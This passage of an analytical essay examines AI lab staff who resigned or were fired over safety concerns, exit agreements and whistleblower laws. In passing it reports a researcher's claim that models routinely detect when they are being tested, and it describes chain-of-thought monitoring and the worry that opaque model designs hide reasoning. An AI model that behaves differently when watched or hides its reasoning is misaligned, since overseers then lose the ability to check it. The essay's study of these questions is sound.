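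Leike's resignation did not save the team or its budget, and the loss of both leaders may have made the team easier to close. Many of its staff were leaving anyway. Transformer found that only three of the ten contributors to a December 2023 announcement of the team's research grants, excluding administrative and communications staff, were still at OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic later in the month of his resignation to lead similar research, so his work continued there, but OpenAI lost an internal critic. OpenAI created a smaller "mission alignment" team in 2024 and had dissolved that too by February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The team's leader said the research was wrapping up.

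### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma posted a letter announcing that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. His work had included defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism. In the letter he warned that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

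Sharma did not say which actions he meant. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Reporters disagreed about who had felt the "pressures to set aside what matters most" that he described. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) applied the phrase to the safety team, while Tech Brew applied it to Sharma himself. The letter was too vague for Anthropic's managers to fix the problem or for outsiders to check it. Sharma may not have wanted either. He planned to study poetry, and he wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected the attention and had "just wished to say goodbye honestly".

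Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's move to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided in ChatGPT more candidly than in any earlier product. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence answers. Hitzig expected those promises to give way because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". Readers can check her prediction against OpenAI's later conduct without taking a view on extinction.

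Two co-founders of xAI also left that week, with friendly farewells. Tech Brew and Entrepreneur presented all four departures as a wave of alarm, but only Sharma had written about danger to the world, and he had not limited it to AI. The evidence supports counting at most one of the four resignations as a warning that AI might kill everyone.

There is no public sign that either company changed course because of these two resignations. It is hard to say what a change would have looked like at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said at Davos that AI was advancing too fast and that regulation should force the leading companies to slow down.

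### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. Other teams then teach it how to behave. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and contributed to GPT-4o, one of the company's most widely used models. Around May 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

Coxon had known the case for AI risk since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. While he was at OpenAI, a friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might endanger the world, but he stayed. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Journal's profile. He said he changed his mind because of the speed of progress,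 the growing difficulty of monitoring models and the pressure of competition, and he cited that summer's break-ins as evidence of the danger. He had carried on for years after hearing the argument against his job, until events made it seem urgent, and Hinton and Bengio described their changes of mind in much the same way.

A week before resigning, Coxon switched from pretraining to safety research, but this did not relieve a "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. The switch makes the effect of his departure harder to estimate, because Anthropic had already lost his work on pretraining and his resignation removed a safety researcher, though a very new one.

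He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan gave the day as Monday, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) said late Tuesday, and Huamani's Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), also said Tuesday. The Turkish outlet Harici reproduced a copy of the post dated 9 September. Time zones would explain that, since Tuesday evening in San Francisco is Wednesday in Istanbul.

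Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares start to vest after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did not say how much the equity was worth. If he had the same invented grant as the engineer in the first section, $4 million vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have brought him the first eighth of it, or $500,000.

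He kept his shares in OpenAI. If they influenced what he said, they would have given him a financial reason to criticise Anthropic and spare OpenAI. He criticised both companies and was, if anything, harder on OpenAI, where he thought many staff had not understood what was at stake.

Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He said that people building the technology "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030, and that senior figures who speak carefully in public express fear in private. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the danger and went ahead because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He called this an arrogant gamble that "shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack".

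Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. According to a Greek summary of his first Wall Street Journal interview, he had found the company's safety work sincere but had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a slowdown across the industry. His view of the company's safety work is consistent with that conclusion if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, however well a company behaves.

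Journalists called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label because he had revealed no secrets. His first-hand evidence covers what colleagues say to each other and how models behave in the laboratory. He said, for example, that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. His view on whether Anthropic will cut corners was a forecast, and he knew only a little more than an informed outsider about how its executives would behave under pressure.

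Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next, but Coxon had discussed remedies. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, a Croatian translation of most of the thread, includes his view that the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American labs on pace more achievable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

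**How others responded.** Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented at first. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he admired Coxon's courage but thought predictions of armageddon were irresponsible. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

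Some of this would have happened without Coxon. Sanders was already working on legislation. Shortly before the post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a warning in which he favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace appeared four days after the post, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when he began writing it. Coxon most plausibly affected the timing and volume of the debate, and the evidence that he changed a company's plans is much weaker.

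### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks replied to Coxon while still working at Anthropic, and they agreed with less of what Coxon said than many headlines implied. When Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here", he meant the claim that staff believe AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that the company was not acting responsibly. Hubinger was replying to a post that millions of people were reading, and he might never have written his statement otherwise. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described it as unprompted.

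Marks, who stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity, said that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably make a system want what its designers intend. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's. He added that many lab employees "desperately want to slow down". He stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

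Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg counted him as another current Anthropic researcher, but Benton had left the company's safety team in late August to join METR, according to Hindustan Times. His agreement with Coxon is still informative, but the two already knew each other, having been on the same British mathematics team as teenagers.

After Coxon's resignation drew attention, his former colleagues vouched for part of what he had said. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that former lab employees had made such claims before, and that he found the responses from people still at Anthropic more shocking. A company can dismiss a researcher who worked there for four months as someone who never settled in more easily than it can dismiss the head of its alignment science team.

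### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and trained models to operate computers before leading a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He left around the end of August 2026, before Coxon's post, so he was not answering Coxon's call. Zarkesh (2026) explained his departure in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writing that he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. The letter is dated 26 November, but press reports say it was published on 1 December, the day he updated it.

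Zarkesh argues that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise on safety easier to justify if it helps the company stay at the frontier. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually many people there came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to accept any decision that might put it behind.

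Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race in several ways. In his view, it advanced the frontier itself and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (a technique called distillation). He also thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish" view of competitors and of China hindered cooperation.

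He also described a source of bias that has little to do with shares. The less Anthropic's staff trust OpenAI, the easier it is for them to justify their own work. Someone who comes to think better of OpenAI has to ask whether she has been speeding up a dangerous technology for no good reason, which is painful for people who see themselves as altruists. Zarkesh wrote that he did not realize how much his own reasoning was motivated until he left. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, had also told Mills of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

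People who leave can still be biased, though. Zarkesh says he had hundreds of conversations over the next three months with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, whose views could have influenced his. Someone who has given up a job also has a reason to believe he was right to leave. Zarkesh had been at Anthropic for almost two years, so nearly half of his first share grant would have vested on the customary schedule. If he still holds those shares, his criticism runs against his financial interest.

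The weakest part of Zarkesh's case is his claim that Anthropic made the race faster overall. The history he gives shows that Anthropic's standards for itself changed, but whether AI would have advanced more slowly without the company depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done in its absence. Karnofsky expects that they would hardly have slowed. Zarkesh makes an informed judgement that they would have, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

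His claim about mistrust is easier to test, because OpenAI had just made an offer. In November it published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI called on other labs to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace development. Labs guard such figures closely, and Zarkesh called their release "a true olive branch". He admitted that a perplexity limit might suit OpenAI commercially, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

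Anthropic could reasonably refuse the proposal on either ground. But if mistrust is the real obstacle, it would probably also refuse versions that fix those faults. Its staff could write down now what they expect OpenAI to do if Anthropic publishes its own figures. If their predictions repeatedly proved too pessimistic, that would support Zarkesh.

A Chinese summary of Business Insider's report on the letter quotes no reply from Anthropic. According to the summary, Zarkesh called the company's culture a "hive mind", said he had himself been prejudiced against Altman, and urged Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more. The summary also reports that Amodei announced steps to slow the development of Anthropic's next model at about the same time. The letter is very unlikely to have caused these steps, because its updated text already praises Anthropic for delaying its next large training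 run and moving researchers to safety work.

Amodei gave the closest thing to a company answer before the letter, in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed evidence that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion of deals for computing power and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the sacrifices were substantial but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic credit for its sacrifices, but he complains that it finds the ones that might lose it the lead so hard to make, and Amodei's reply does not settle that point.

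### Sincerity and accuracy

Giving up money is good evidence that a person means what she says, but much weaker evidence that she is right, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Coxon lost his shares, so he gained nothing if his warning made Anthropic look powerful, and the warning can't be dismissed as marketing. In the earlier invented example, the chance that the risk was high was 88 percent after a disinterested expert's warning, compared with 67 percent after a warning that might be marketing.

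That 88 percent assumes that the outsider picked the expert before asking her opinion, whereas people who resign in alarm select themselves. A company with thousands of staff will probably include somebody worried enough to leave, whether the true risk is high or low, so learning that one such person exists should barely change anyone's estimate. The reasons they give can still be informative, especially when others can check them, as OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted Leike's complaint.

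Warnings also become more frequent as a company grows. If one Anthropic employee in 1,000 resigned with a public warning each year, whatever the company did, there would be about one warning a year with the 940 employees of late 2024 and about five with 5,300. A newspaper would report growing alarm even though employees were no more worried than before.

The sample also misses people who say nothing publicly. Contented staff rarely publish essays about staying, and some worried people leave without explaining why. Transformer learned from the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe's LinkedIn page that he had left OpenAI in April 2024. His silence could mean that he had no complaint or that he preferred to keep it private. Benton would have looked like another quiet leaver if he had not written about the danger after joining METR. Interviews with everyone who left a lab in a given year, conducted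 by someone the company did not choose, would be far more informative than another viral post.

### Attention and influence

Leike's posts drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's letter about 1 million, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. Attention did not follow the quality of the evidence. Leike was far more senior than Coxon, had run the team he was writing about, and described a specific shortage.

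Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64 percent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and politicians of both American parties had found that opposing the industry was popular. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Coxon also had help from people in AI safety, whose advice he sought after deciding on his own to leave, and from researchers at non-profits, who quickly shared his posts. Supporters of faster development took this as proof of a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies.

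A large audience can still give politicians a reason to act, and Coxon's audience evidently got their attention. There is less evidence that resignations and warnings have influenced the companies themselves. OpenAI closed Leike's team, and there is no sign that Sharma or Hitzig changed a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training before Coxon posted.

While still working at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks gave a numerical estimate of the danger, admitted that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and said that money is part of the reason companies carry on. Their posts did not criticise any particular decision by Anthropic. Leike and Zarkesh criticised their employers' decisions only after leaving. An employee who mainly wants to tell the public how large she thinks the risk is may therefore not need to resign, at least at Anthropic, but one who wants to say that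 her company has broken a promise probably has more to fear if she stays.

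## Dismissals, secrecy agreements and legal protection

An employee who accuses her company of breaking a safety promise risks losing her job. Most American lab staff work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A dismissed employee loses her unvested shares, as she would if she resigned. The engineer in the earlier invented example, whose shares had tripled in price, would lose $6 million if fired after two years. She would keep her vested shares unless her contract let the company cancel them or buy them back.

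The company could also sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets. The effect on her future employment is harder to predict. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI, but he was one of the best-known people in his field, and a junior engineer may not find a new job as easily.

How much an employee risks by reporting a safety concern depends on whom she tells. If she finds that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, she can tell a manager or the board, a government authority, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a journalist. American whistleblower law mainly protects reports made within the company or to the government, and usually only if she is reporting illegal conduct. An evaluator is a private organisation, so she may lose her job for giving it confidential information, even if her company invited it in.

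### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Transformer, he said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that included a promise never to criticise the company, known as a non-disparagement agreement. Signatories also had to keep the agreement secret. Staff who did not sign within 60 days could lose even their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He estimated that this was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

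A company can silence people with such a clause without ever enforcing it. If a departing employee has $2 million in vested shares and sees a 5 percent chance of losing them if she doesn't sign, her expected loss from refusing is $100,000. She may have no criticism to make yet, so she signs. If she later learns something alarming, she will already have promised to keep quiet. Because she must also keep the agreement secret, new recruits don't find out that they will face the same choice.

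Kokotajlo's public remarks about giving up his equity were among the first clues that the agreement existed. Events then moved quickly:

- On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox.
- On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.
- On 22 May Vox published company documents that contained the clause and bore the signatures of Altman and other executives. This made his ignorance harder to believe, although executives do sign papers they have not read closely.
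- On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

Kokotajlo kept his shares, and press exposure had changed a specific rule in six days.

Leike published his complaint about computing power on the same day as the first Vox article, and there is no sign that his old team gained anything from it. The exit agreement was much easier to challenge. Reporters had the documents, so OpenAI could not dispute what they contained. Every employee with vested shares had a reason to object, including those who thought AI was perfectly safe. And if OpenAI had never used the clause, as Altman said, it gave up almost nothing by dropping it, whereas more computing power for Leike's team would have meant less for products. The affair is good evidence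 that exposure can remove an unpopular rule that a company can easily give up, but much weaker evidence about whether exposure can delay a training run.

The affair also affected a rival, Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and had been removing them since 1 June. That month the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other terms. They said these terms required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators.

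### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

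1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns about risk with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
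4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had conceded most of the first demand twelve days earlier. California has since made part of the second compulsory by requiring the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the reports go to the company, not to an independent organisation.

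No frontier lab is known to have accepted the fourth demand. It would let employees decide for themselves that the official processes had failed, and an employee who was wrong might reveal a valuable secret to a competitor. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

Kokotajlo remained critical of OpenAI after it ended the exit agreements. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what they could publish. He had left four months earlier, so he had first-hand knowledge only of the period before that. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

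### Earlier disputes over dismissals

In April 2024, while the exit agreements were still secret, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked with it before moving to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

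Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's protection against theft by foreign spies. He said OpenAI had told him this memo was a reason it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

In a similar dispute in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that almost nobody in the executive's position can prove retaliation. An innocent employer would also struggle to prove that it had not retaliated, and a dismissal soon after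 a complaint will look suspicious whatever caused it.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang and others, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor models this way. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but harder to supervise.

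Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the months before the dismissals. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such opaque designs. Balesni sent a link to it to about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He was also in touch with Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the logs.

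On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but OpenAI investigated the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear on the encrypted messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

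Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak thinks he was fired because he had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. He says talking to METR was his job, but managers told him only that he had done it in the wrong way, gave no details and put nothing in writing.

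Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed secrets from it first and kept his managers informed. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and nearly a year earlier she had asked the company to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

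An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* adds that the company believed it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders published a longer statement, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced in full. They said the researchers had broken clear policies and that the breach of trust went beyond anything in the researchers' published letter.

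OpenAI's leaders denied that raising concerns had played any part in the dismissals. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so, that staff argued about safety every day and that the company forgave good-faith mistakes. They said they had "championed" the three researchers' voices and supported their work. They also agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to preserve the ability to monitor models. They gave no details of the violations because the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

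OpenAI had real grounds to worry about leaks. Its model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* noted that police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms only weeks earlier. But the company gave the three researchers different explanations, by their account none of them in writing, and then played down the one it had given Wang. That looks like a search for a pretext, though the explanations could also differ because the three broke the same policy in different ways. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether there was a leak.

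Safety work may have exposed the three to suspicion even if nobody meant to punish them for it. Suppose thirty people know about a secret design, and five of them regularly discuss safety with outsiders. After a leak, investigators will start with those five. They will probably find some breach of the communication rules, because people who talk to outsiders most have the most chances to break them, even if someone else was the leaker. Balesni partly hoped for an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as wishing it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

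The public evidence doesn't show whether the three broke a rule, how serious any breach was, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone less outspoken for the same thing. Investigators also questioned other staff, and how OpenAI treated them would be especially informative. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders about ordinary business and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would become much more likely. OpenAI's account would become much more likely if it had dismissed people with no interest in safety for similar conduct.

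By early December neither side had published such evidence, and no court was known to have ruled on the dismissals. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem found at every major lab, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case could make internal documents public, though not necessarily any about the three researchers.

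The three also worried about their former colleagues. In an open letter on 8 October, they told OpenAI's board and safety committees that staff no longer knew which contacts with outside experts were allowed, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak later said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is true, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can only protect themselves by avoiding everything the three did, including work that was part of the job.

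The researchers also predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but this had not happened by the end of October. That month OpenAI said it had run a pilot with embedded evaluators from METR and Redwood, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. California's Labor Code, for example, forbids employers from punishing a worker for telling a manager or a public authority about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. Federal law also shields her from liability if she reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Companies listed on a stock exchange may not punish staff who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees have had this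 protection since the company listed in November 2026. It covers them if, for example, they report that the company lied to investors about a safety test.

None of these laws covers a report about a training run that is dangerous but lawful, a gap that the "Right to Warn" letter criticized.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees who report that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a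 biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and, in most cases, tell officers and directors about reports every quarter.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon probably fell outside it at least until his last week at Anthropic, when he moved to safety research. The law also protects only reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, so it would not have protected Coxon's public posts or a message to METR.

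Korbak, Balesni and Wang probably had jobs that SB 53 covers. They could argue that the law protected their internal warnings about opaque models, though OpenAI could reply that the danger they described was not specific enough. If they showed that protected warnings had contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court could then examine the evidence that the company has kept private. But if OpenAI dismissed them only for how they communicated with outsiders, SB 53 would not help them.

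The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act on 24 November 2025, but the EU's general protections against retaliation did not cover those reports until 2 August 2026. For the eight months in between, people who used the channel could not be sure of protection. Unlike the American laws, the EU rules sometimes protect employees who go public. They apply if an employee reported a breach to the authorities and they failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger. She still generally has to be reporting a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger might count as a breach. Most frontier researchers work in the United States, and these rules would probably not protect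 someone dismissed in San Francisco.

DeepMind's London staff have broader protection in one respect. Britain's Employment Rights Act protects workers who report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if they don't claim that anyone has broken the law.

| Law | Managers | Authorities | Outside evaluator | Press and public | Covers lawful dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
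| California Labor Code (general) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for some staff | Yes, for some staff | No | No | Yes, if catastrophic |
| EU whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | In limited cases | Generally no |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes | In limited cases | In limited cases | Yes, if someone is in danger |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if substantial |

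The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bipartisan bill in the last row, would protect more people than SB 53, including contractors and former employees, whatever their job. According to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), it would cover reports of broken laws and of a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology.

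An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and sue if the department did not act. According to Congress.wiki, remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The value of the remedies would depend on how courts treated equity. If the engineer who forfeited $6 million in shares won her case after a year, double back pay on her $300,000 salary would be $600,000. She would still lose most of what the company took from her unless the court also counted the lost shares or restored her job and vesting schedule. The bill offers no reward for reporting, although in the study of corporate fraud, employees exposed far more cases in health care, where the law does pay them.

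Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill could still pass then, since it has three Democratic sponsors in the Senate, but newly elected members may prefer to write their own.

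### The companies' own policies

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in summer 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI released it in 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms their right to report to government agencies.

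In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy, including lawful ones, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That promise protects criticism but not the disclosure of confidential information. Google's general code of conduct, which also covers DeepMind staff, forbids retaliation and provides a helpline but contains little specific to the dangers of advanced AI.

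Publishing the policy helps because employees can read the terms before they take the job, and outsiders can quote them if the company breaks them. But the company still investigates complaints and decides what counts as retaliation. OpenAI had a published policy when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and the two sides disagree about whether the three had followed the rules.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with outside evaluators. Anthropic took a step towards this in October 2026, when it gave METR access similar to an employee's. It told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architecture. Staff therefore have less need to guess what they may tell METR. But model architecture covers the kind of design that Balesni was worried about, so an Anthropic employee with the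 same concern could not give METR the details.

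## What companies changed after pressure and engagement

Engagement means working with a lab by advising it, funding it, testing its models or negotiating with it. METR, for example, got researchers inside Anthropic by negotiating with the company. Pressure means making a lab's present conduct harder to continue, by exposing or criticising it or by threatening the lab with the loss of staff. Journalists got OpenAI to drop its exit agreements by publishing them. People who engage with a lab gain information and access that they could lose by criticising it, so they have a reason to keep quiet. People who apply pressure can speak more freely but usually know less.

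### A test for influence

Campaigners are always asking the labs for something, and the labs often change their plans, so some changes will match somebody's demand by chance. Suppose a company delays a model in four quarters out of ten because of engineering problems. A group that demands a delay every quarter will seem to win 40 percent of the time, even if nobody at the company reads its letters. A change is good evidence of influence if it meets five conditions:

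1. Somebody asked for it beforehand, clearly enough that others can check whether they got it.
2. The company did what they asked, and not merely something in the same spirit.
3. The change cost the company money, time or freedom to act.
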